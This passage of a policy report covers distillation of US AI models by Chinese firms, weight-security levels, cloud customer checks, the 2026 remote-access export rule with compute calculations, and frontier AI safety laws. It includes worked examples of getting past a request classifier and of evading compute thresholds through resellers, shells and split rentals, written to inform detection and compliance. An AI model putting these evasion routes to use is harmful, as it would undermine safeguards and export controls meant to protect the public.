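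Per-account usage limits would catch little of this. The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might make. Some accounts were probably far more active than others, but a developer still has to look for patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment details and nearly identical prompts. Cloud companies that resell the model hold some of the evidence, because the networks spread their requests across those platforms too.

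In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026): the four in the table, plus StepFun and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). The agencies said that the six had taken billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about this.

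The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. This may be a slip, but it is a reason to be cautious about details that nobody else has confirmed.

The agencies advise developers to watch for accounts that run day and night and for new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also suggest making answers less useful to suspected distillers or secretly switching those accounts to a weaker model. Secret changes are risky when the developer only suspects distillation, because a university running a large experiment could show the same signs and publish wrong results. Asking for proof of identity first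 would be safer.

Even perfect monitoring would not catch all copying. Foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

### Is copying outputs a security harm?

The clearest violation is breach of contract, because the accused companies used false accounts to get a service that the seller had refused them, then used it for a purpose that the terms prohibit. It is less certain whether they also broke the law. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, states that distillation itself is not illegal. US officials say that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique and said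 they were open to acting against real theft.

Critics see distillation as ordinary competition and US companies' complaints about it as somewhat hypocritical. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use. Kobie (2026) reports in *What is AI distillation?* that China has denied the US accusations and accused US companies of distilling Chinese models. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai treat the US accusations as a pretext for new technology controls.

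But hypocrisy wouldn't make a copied model less dangerous. Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, that foreign governments can use them for cyberattacks and surveillance, and that distillation lets Chinese developers get around US limits on chips. The argument about safeguards is the strongest. The outputs most useful for training a coding agent contain few refusals, so a model trained on them learns to code without learning when to refuse. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can use it.

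But the number of exchanges shows how much text a company took, and is a poor measure of how dangerous its model became. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly slow the later stages of training, which refine a model for particular tasks. The large training runs that give a model its basic abilities depend more on access to chips.

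As with stolen weights, the security risk depends on which dangerous abilities the copier gains. A campaign aimed at finding and exploiting software flaws could be a security matter, while one aimed at customer service is a commercial matter, however many accounts it uses. Developers can run the same cyber and biology tests on the copier's new model and its predecessor to see whether the new model improved most on the tasks that the campaign targeted. This wouldn't prove that copying caused the improvement, since the rival may also have improved its own methods, but it would be much better evidence than a count of exchanges.

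### Resisting a major state without stopping research

Security at SL5 would change how researchers work. Under the draft standard, a developer would keep the weights in sealed areas of a network with no outside connection, and any code would have to be tested and digitally signed before it could run there. Each area would have to be in a single building. Large transfers between buildings would have to be made on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

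Their argument for accepting these drawbacks rests on AI that automates AI research. A state that stole such a model could use it to build better ones, so the theft would matter far more than a few months of access to a good chatbot. The drawbacks are also easier to manage for this kind of model. Its main users would be the developer's own researchers, so the company could disconnect it from the internet, which it can't do with a product that millions of people use.

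Sceptics question how much SL5 would help and whether it is worth the burden on research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people are allowed to access them, while others called restricting access that far unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top state. If no defence would, SL5 would slow research without stopping such a state from stealing the weights.

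Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that accepts the delays alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate its AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. The IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal for a national sprint towards SL5. Government help would spread the cost and could provide what companies can't, such as background checks as thorough as those used by intelligence agencies.

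Securing a model's weights does not protect a developer's other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable training method in a short conversation. Stealing a released model may also give a thief only a short lead, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. That short lead weakens the case for SL5 security for models already on sale. The argument is much weaker for unreleased models, which may be well ahead of anything the public can download.

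Some protection is available sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre that engineers could build with proven technology to run finished models. The design allows only limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the report recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be less suitable for research teams that change their code often.

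As a compromise, the task force wants developers to prepare now so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which means ordering suitable buildings and influencing chip designs years ahead. This is a sensible way to handle the disagreement, because it delays the largest burden on research until a model needs the protection. The plan's weakness is its timetable. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive that AI able to build its successor may be only one or two years away. If those forecasts are right, the models most worth stealing could arrive before the facilities to protect them are ready.

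## Assessing who rents computing power and for what

A compute provider has to find out who ultimately benefits from the computing power it rents out and whether their use of it could harm national security. The provider may not be able to tell either from the name on the contract. For example, a customer in Singapore may be buying on behalf of a company in Shenzhen.

### From bank checks to cloud checks

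Many countries try to prevent money laundering by requiring banks to verify who their clients are and report suspicious transactions, a practice called know your customer (KYC). In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government extend KYC to companies that rent out computing power. They argued that this would allow finer control than limits on chip sales, because a provider can cap a customer's computing power or suspend access at any time, while a seller can't take a chip back after delivery. To spare ordinary customers, they wanted the checks to apply only above a threshold, which officials would adjust as the technology changed.

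The US government itself proposed a wider rule in January 2024. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify the identity of their foreign customers in general. It drew on two executive orders. Trump signed the first in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had entered US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. The second, Biden's Executive Order 14110, added the concern about AI training.

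*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes what the proposal would have required. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and identified the people who ultimately owned each account. If a foreign customer planned to train a large AI model, the provider would also have reported the expected computing power, the start and end dates, details of the model, and the customer's security practices and past breaches. Providers would have had to report training by their resellers' customers too. The government could then have ordered a provider to close a dangerous account or refuse to open one.

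According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider would have had to report once it had "knowledge" of a transaction that "results or could result in" the training of a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The word "could" set a low bar, since almost any large rental of AI chips could result in such a model.

i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected, citing "grave concerns" about harm to its industry and users' privacy. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim but argued that the measures would be ineffective, create new privacy risks and make US cloud companies less competitive. Allison and Triolo pointed out a more basic problem, that providers would have to ask customers about safety tests and security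 breaches, and a customer with something to hide could lie.

Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024. In January 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110, one of the two executive orders on which the proposal was based, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted. In spring 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology noted that US cloud providers were still not legally required to verify their customers. By then, BIS was using export controls to press companies to make similar checks.

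### Red flags for chip sellers and data centres

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for licensing chip exports worldwide. On 13 May, it published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists "red flags" that a buyer may pass chips on to someone who isn't allowed to have them.

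Warning signs listed in Crowell's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* include a buyer who gives no final delivery address and a data centre that can't confirm it has the infrastructure to run the chips. Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden Era AI Diffusion Rule* adds sudden jumps in orders and the use of residential addresses. It also reports a warning against "self-blinding", which means avoiding information that might reveal a violation.

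A policy statement issued with the guidance dealt with computing services more directly. According to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, anyone supplying chips to an IaaS provider might need a licence if the provider used them to train models for companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for training models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if they had broken no rule. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* notes that BIS referred to non-US providers, whereas its earlier texts had mentioned only US ones.

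The statement left providers to judge how likely each customer was to support military work, but in November 2026 BIS replaced part of that judgement with a number.

### The remote access rule

By then, renting had become a major source of computing power for Chinese developers. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that overseas data centres could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Rimjhim Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

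A Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The section requires a company to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives covered customers access to more than a set amount of computing power.

| Element | What section 744.24 covers |
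|---|---|
| Covered customers | Companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries |
| Amount | More than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips that covered customers can use |
| Location | One data centre, or several linked ones, outside the United States |
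| Who may need a licence | The chip seller, and later the data centre's owner or operator |
| Exceptions | None of the usual licence exceptions; an exclusion for commercial recommender systems |
| How BIS decides | Case by case |

Linked data centres are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by putting 400 chips in each of two buildings and running them as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they offer covered customers from the rest.

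Using an intermediary doesn't remove the need for a licence either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule extends to a customer from elsewhere who trains or helps to train models for a covered company, or provides models to one. Read literally, the last category could include a French developer that rents chips in Norway and sells access to its chatbot to a Chinese airline.

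"Knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. To show that it lacks knowledge, a chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the problem before going ahead.

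This presumption gives sellers a reason to make customer checks a condition of sale. Without it, a seller who asked few questions could hope to plead ignorance, but now a seller risks a violation by shipping to a data centre that won't answer its questions. BIS wants the checks to cover ownership so that companies can't escape the rule through restructurings or spin-offs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

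The amount of Chinese ownership that makes a customer "covered" is less certain. Most law firms describe the licence requirement in terms of headquarters and ultimate parents. Jones Day also includes companies owned or controlled by people or entities in a covered country, and Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control. If a Chinese fund holds 40% of a Singaporean customer's shares, the provider should therefore find out who appoints the customer's directors and who can veto its major decisions.

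The rule still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre later begins supplying covered customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in importing the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers shipping without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement.

Data centres that were already supplying a "significant" volume to covered customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then would not be enough. Those without a licence by the deadline must stop supplying those customers or face future export restrictions. The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, but according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it is reasonable to expect that more than 12 million TPP would count.

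The exclusion for commercial recommender systems covers tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that also generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. A provider will find it hard to verify that a customer's system qualifies, because it can't normally look at the code and an online retailer can use the same chips to rank shoes and to train a language model. A contract that forbids other uses and allows an independent inspection would give better evidence than the customer's word.

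The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers diversion more likely there. This requirement excludes recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States if the exporter files monthly reports, but these recipients still need to comply with section 744.24.

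### Data centres inside the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover computing power rented from a data centre in the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that chips installed there have not been exported, and that the EAR defines a "transfer (in-country)" as a change within a foreign country. Coverage depends on where the chips are, so the section applies to an American cloud company's site in Tokyo but not to its site in Virginia.

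A Chinese company could thus rent 5,000 chips in Virginia without triggering this rule. The provider would still have some duties. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) reports that BIS's May 2025 guidance also covered Americans who provide "support" knowing it may assist AI training for companies based in embargoed countries. But BIS's most precise threshold applies abroad, and the 2024 proposal to require customer checks by American providers at home never became binding.

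Congress could close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate had not by late November 2026, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues that even if the bill passes, providers would need strong KYC checks to know which customers to refuse.

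### What 12 million TPP can do

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The formula is twice the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each number in bits. The doubling is there because each step contains two operations. Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

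989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

With 8-bit numbers, the chip is twice as fast but each number is half as long, so its TPP stays the same.

Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre passes the threshold when covered customers can use 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. By National Law Review's calculations, 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would also be enough. The 95 H100 servers draw about one megawatt in total, whereas BIS's 2025 guidance drew attention to data centres above ten megawatts.

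To estimate how much training those 758 chips could do in a year, assume they achieve 40% of their peak speed, since chips spend part of any training run waiting for data. A year has about 31.5 million seconds:

758 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 31.5 million × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

That is just below 10^25, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. At this rate, the cluster would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 and more than ten years to reach 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve those times.

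The threshold is therefore low if the aim is to catch only the largest training runs. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. But BIS wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and a developer could still use 758 chips to, for example, refine an existing model or train a smaller one on another model's answers. A low threshold also leaves some margin for algorithms that need less computing power.

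Total TPP is a poor measure of danger in other ways too. It measures capacity rather than completed training, so a provider can't tell from TPP alone whether a customer will use the chips for a week or three years. It also combines customers, so ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would pass the threshold with 800 between them, although none could train a frontier model alone. A provider should keep a running total for each group of linked sites, because even an 80-chip contract could take the total past the threshold and make a licence necessary.

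A customer outside the covered countries can rent ten times as much computing power without triggering section 744.24, provided it isn't acting for a covered company. Some harmful uses also need very little computing power, so an attacker who runs an existing model may look like any other small customer. A provider that complies with the section therefore still has other national security risks to assess.

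### A reseller with a Chinese parent behind it

Suppose a data centre operator in Japan rents 800 H100s to a reseller in Singapore. The operator checks the reseller's registration, directors and shareholders, and finds no link to a covered country. If it stops there, it will record a Singaporean customer and no covered use.

The reseller rents all 800 chips to a robotics company, also registered in Singapore. A holding company in Hong Kong owns the robotics company, and a manufacturer headquartered in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The ultimate parent is therefore in China, which is in Country Group D:5. The 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP, so the arrangement exceeds the threshold. If the data centre knows these facts, it needs a licence before it supplies the service.

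Suppose the reseller refuses to name its client, citing confidentiality. The data centre then can't tell its chip supplier who uses the machines, so the supplier has an unresolved red flag. The supplier can't safely deliver more chips for that data centre until someone provides the missing information.

If the client were instead a Singaporean firm with no Chinese owner, it could still be training a model for the manufacturer in Shenzhen, and the computing power would then still benefit a covered company. The data centre therefore has to ask who will receive the finished model as well as who owns the client. Its contract should require the reseller to identify its clients, pass on the same duty to any further resellers, and report changes of ownership. Without such a clause, the data centre could lose track of the real user after its first check.

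### What billing and usage records reveal

Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions about the contract, the ultimate beneficiary, the parent company, intermediaries and later changes of use. A provider's ordinary records can help answer each, but they show how much computing power a customer uses more reliably than why the customer uses it.

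| Question | Useful records | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power does the customer have? | Chips reserved and hours billed | They omit what the customer rents elsewhere |
| Who is paying? | Bank details, invoices, changes of payer | A shell company can pay from its own account |
| Who owns the customer? | Company registers, shareholder documents | Nominees can hold shares for someone else |
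| Who is using the machines? | Login addresses, administrator accounts | Users can route traffic through another country |
| Is the customer training a model? | Power use, traffic between machines | The records don't show what the model is for |
| Who will benefit? | Contracts, grant records, public tenders | The relevant agreement may be secret |

Comparing the bill with the customer's means can expose a shell company. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, renting 800 H100s costs about $17.5 million a year. If a company founded four months ago has two employees and no product, the provider should ask where the money comes from. Real start-ups can look like this too, but they can usually name investors whom the provider can call. A shell company set up to hide its owner would need other people to support its story.

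Splitting work between providers is harder to detect. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five independent data centres. None of the rentals would reach 12 million TPP, but together the 3,500 chips could perform about 4.4 × 10^25 operations in a year at the same 40% of peak speed. The developer might struggle to train one model over slow connections between the sites, but it could easily use them for separate experiments or for serving customers. If the developer connected the sites itself, the operators might not know that their data centres were linked. A regulator could notice the combined total only if providers filed reports that it could add up, as Heim and colleagues proposed.

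Outside records can reveal who is renting computing power. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* recounts that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Amazon Web Services to remotely access Nvidia A100 and H100 chips that it couldn't have bought directly. Reuters journalists discovered this by searching Chinese procurement documents.

The case is good evidence that outsiders had no regular way to learn about such rentals. It is weaker evidence about Amazon, since the procurement documents don't establish what the company knew or whether it had checked the customer. The new rule might not have prevented the rental either, because Section 744.24 would apply only if the machines were outside the United States and the university's use, added to that of other covered customers, exceeded 12 million TPP. But a provider could do the same kind of search itself. Tenders, research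 papers and job advertisements take little effort to check, and the customer usually wrote them for another audience.

Privacy limits how closely a provider can examine its customers. KYC supporters argue that customer checks don't show the government a user's private content, just as banks can identify their clients without publishing their accounts. This is a fair answer to the charge of mass surveillance, but a list of who rents how much computing power, and for which project, can still reveal trade secrets. Before the 2024 proposal was finalised, French AI experts warned President Macron that it threatened privacy and trade secrets.

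A provider can limit the intrusion by matching its checks to the risk. It could confirm identity and payment for small customers, trace ownership for anyone renting a few dozen advanced chips, and ask about the project and its beneficiaries well before the total for covered customers nears 12 million TPP. The provider would be justified in refusing an extension if the answers conflicted with the usage records without explanation, even if it couldn't prove what the customer was doing.

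### Does BIS have authority over a service?

For years, BIS told companies that computing services were outside its rules. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud company doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The chip stays where it is, and the customer receives only the results of its calculations.

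WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds it unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access, but it issued the rule even though the bill hasn't passed. WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement within the government, since BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

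BIS calls section 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls". Companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to receive advanced chips, wherever they were, and renting the same chips gave them much the same benefit. In its announcement, BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round those restrictions. Legally, the rule controls how people use the hardware. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", for which it can require a licence even if the chip does not move.

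This argument is strongest for new shipments. BIS routinely restricts exports of goods because of how the buyer will use them, and a chip seller is clearly exporting goods. The argument is weaker for a foreign operator that lawfully bought its chips two years ago and now signs a Chinese customer. The EAR defines a transfer within a country to include a change of end use, which helps BIS. But if every new cloud customer can amount to a change of end use, little seems to remain of the advice that the service itself was outside the rules.

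The uncertainty may matter less in practice than in court, because a data centre that won a lawsuit against BIS would still depend on sellers for chips. Akshita Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report that sellers told specialised AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, to exclude Chinese customers if they wanted more chips. The warning went further than the rule, since it covered even neoclouds that rented out only part of their capacity to Chinese firms.

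### Does the rule reach back to 2023?

The new threshold applies from November 2026, but BIS also reinterpreted an older control, section 744.23(a)(3). Since October 2023, that section has required a licence for advanced chips going abroad "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. BIS now maintains that "for" always included chips in someone else's data centre if such an entity bought them, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power.

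This test can apply below 12 million TPP. If a foreign data centre has 1,000 H100s and a Chinese company rents 600 of them, the rented chips total about 9.5 million TPP, but the company uses 60% of the capacity. On BIS's reading, whoever exported those chips for that arrangement after October 2023 needed a licence. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves voluntarily.

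The wording gives BIS some support, because a chip can be "for" someone who never takes delivery. Nvidia had also said before the new rule that it wouldn't sell to customers who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, so a 50% limit wasn't entirely new to the industry. But Nvidia may have adopted its limit out of caution, and a seller's policy can't establish what the law required.

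The evidence against BIS's reading is stronger. BIS's published advice treated computing services as outside the EAR, and the agency supported a bill to bring remote access under export controls. Allison and Triolo wrote in 2024 that the 2022 and 2023 chip controls had left cloud rental unrestricted, and they saw the KYC proposal partly as an attempt to address that gap. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". National Law Review treats the position as a retroactive ban on a business that had appeared lawful.

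Companies must now decide whether to disclose conduct that BIS may punish but that may not have been a violation. A provider can begin by listing each foreign site that received advanced chips after October 2023 and calculating the largest share of the site's computing power that covered companies used. It will need those figures whether it discloses, challenges BIS's interpretation or does neither.

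### Will foreign customers leave US suppliers?

ITIF objected that the customer checks proposed in 2024 would weaken American cloud companies, and the same objection applies to the 2026 rule. Allison and Triolo had predicted that unilateral US checks could strengthen Europeans who want to favour their own providers. If enough customers moved to suppliers that used no US technology, American companies would lose sales and the US government would lose information about who was training what.

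Chinese developers can't easily do without US chips yet. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying the rule "sets everyone back in China". He expected delays in training the company's next models. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, said Chinese AI firms still depended heavily on Nvidia's best chips. This suggests the rule will have some of its intended effect. But the rule also gives those firms a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, and Alibaba already makes its own and is investing heavily in data centres.

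BIS says it wants to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes" while preventing uses that threaten US security. Parts of the rule fit that aim, including case-by-case licence review and the exclusion for recommender systems. But the sellers' blanket warnings could undo some of this flexibility, because a Chinese retailer may lose access to chips that BIS was willing to let it use.

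Customers with no Chinese connection may be more likely to leave, since they have more suppliers to choose from. A Brazilian bank might object if its data centre sends the bank's ownership records to an American chip seller. The data centre could instead do the check itself, give the seller a signed statement of the result and the method, and keep the documents for BIS to inspect. That would protect more of the bank's privacy, but it would work only if BIS accepts the statement as "sufficient information".

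## What laws require developers to assess

The remote access rule requires chip sellers and compute providers to look into their customers, whereas the laws on frontier developers concern the models themselves. These are mainly California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, also mentions a frontier safety law in Illinois. Congress has not passed a law of this kind.

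| | California | New York, as amended | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same models as in California, with two tiers of developer | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10^25 operations | Companies whose AI systems took at least 10^26 operations to train and meet further criteria set by the science ministry |
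| Which risks | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk | Any risk during the system's life; no list |
| When | Before release or extensive internal use | As in California | Before release and throughout the model's life | Throughout the system's life |
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | In part | No explicit mention |
| Public documents | Framework; summary of each model's assessment | Framework and disclosures | Summaries in some cases | None |
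| Sent to the state | Summaries on internal use; incidents | Disclosures; incidents | Framework, full report on each model, incidents | Results of the safety work |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |

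### California lets the company choose its tests

In California, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. The statute, which AGORA reproduces in full, does not set capability thresholds or specify any tests.

When the company releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can meet this requirement by disclosing that none did, unless it committed to using them in its own framework.

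Frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue have to publish only a short report with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It does not have to include a risk assessment. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up could train a frontier model and skip even the short report without risking a fine under the act.

Large developers' duties begin before a model's public release. Their framework must explain how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any internal-use assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. The public doesn't see these summaries. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill removed the summaries from the disclosure requirements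 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. One of Anthropic's break-ins involved an unreleased research model, the kind of model the public will learn least about.

### New York dropped its ban on unreasonable risk

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

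The amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed the ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the text with text from California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must now implement, publish and adhere to a framework. The two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a developer's internal use of its model as well as its release.

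New York kept a stronger regulator than California. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act creates an office with the power to write rules in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. California's Office of Emergency Services can write rules only on which federal incident-reporting standards it will accept. If New York officials find the first frameworks too vague, they may be able to demand more detail without new legislation.

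State fines will be small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the cap as $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover would be $600 million.

### The EU asks for a judgement on each model

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by attacking them to find flaws. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. These duties apply to developers based outside the EU as soon as they put such a model on the EU market.

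The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for complying with Article 55. Signatories identify the systemic risks, build scenarios, estimate the risk in each and compare it with criteria they set earlier. They then send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. According to the law firm BCLP, the office must receive the report before the model goes on the market, and signatories must reassess the risks at least every 12 months. A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

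The AI Office therefore receives much more information than any US authority does. The public may receive less, because the Code asks developers to publish summaries only where doing so would help to assess or reduce the risk.

Internal use is a weak point in the EU act. Its recitals, which explain how to read it, generally exclude a model that a company uses only for internal processes and that isn't essential to a product for others. Once the company markets the model, the assessment must also cover the model's development and use. A developer that kept its best model for its own research could therefore have no duties under the EU act, even though it would have to send California a summary every quarter.

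### South Korea has the same duty with a small fine

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of their largest AI systems. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT. Large foreign developers with no office in the country must appoint a local representative, who submits the results for them.

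The article does not list weapons, cyberattacks or any other kind of harm. A company could assess only risks such as biased answers and unreliable advice and leave out national security, at least until the ministry objected. If an assessment is poor, the ministry first orders the company to correct it, and can fine the company only if it ignores the order. A fine of 30 million won would hardly affect a frontier developer, so the act's effect depends on whether the company wants good relations with the Korean government.

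### Following a framework and limiting risk

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a company to publish its promises and keep them, which a regulator can check by comparing the company's documents with its conduct. A duty to keep risk at or below an acceptable level instead makes compliance depend on how much risk the model still poses after safeguards, no matter how carefully the company followed its procedures.

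Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether a new model helps novices make a biological weapon. If the model does, the developer will add a classifier that screens requests, and its chief scientist will review the result before release.

The model turns out to help novices a great deal. The developer adds a classifier that stops 60% of dangerous requests, and bans accounts after three attempts. An attacker who makes three independent attempts has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6^3) of getting at least one dangerous answer. The chief scientist reviews this figure but approves the release because a rival is about to launch, and the developer publishes an accurate summary.

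The developer has kept all three promises, so it has complied with SB 53. If the law also capped an attacker's chance of getting a dangerous answer at 5%, the developer would be far above the limit. To meet it, the classifier would have to block about 98.3% of requests, since 0.983^3 is roughly 0.95. Until then, the developer would have to withhold the model or find another safeguard.

A company breaks SB 53 if it skips an outside test that it promised in its framework, even if its model is harmless and exceeds no risk limit.

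The EU Code comes closer to setting a risk limit. Its fourth commitment, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, commits signatories to specify which systemic risks they will accept, determine whether the model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that signatories must set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance.

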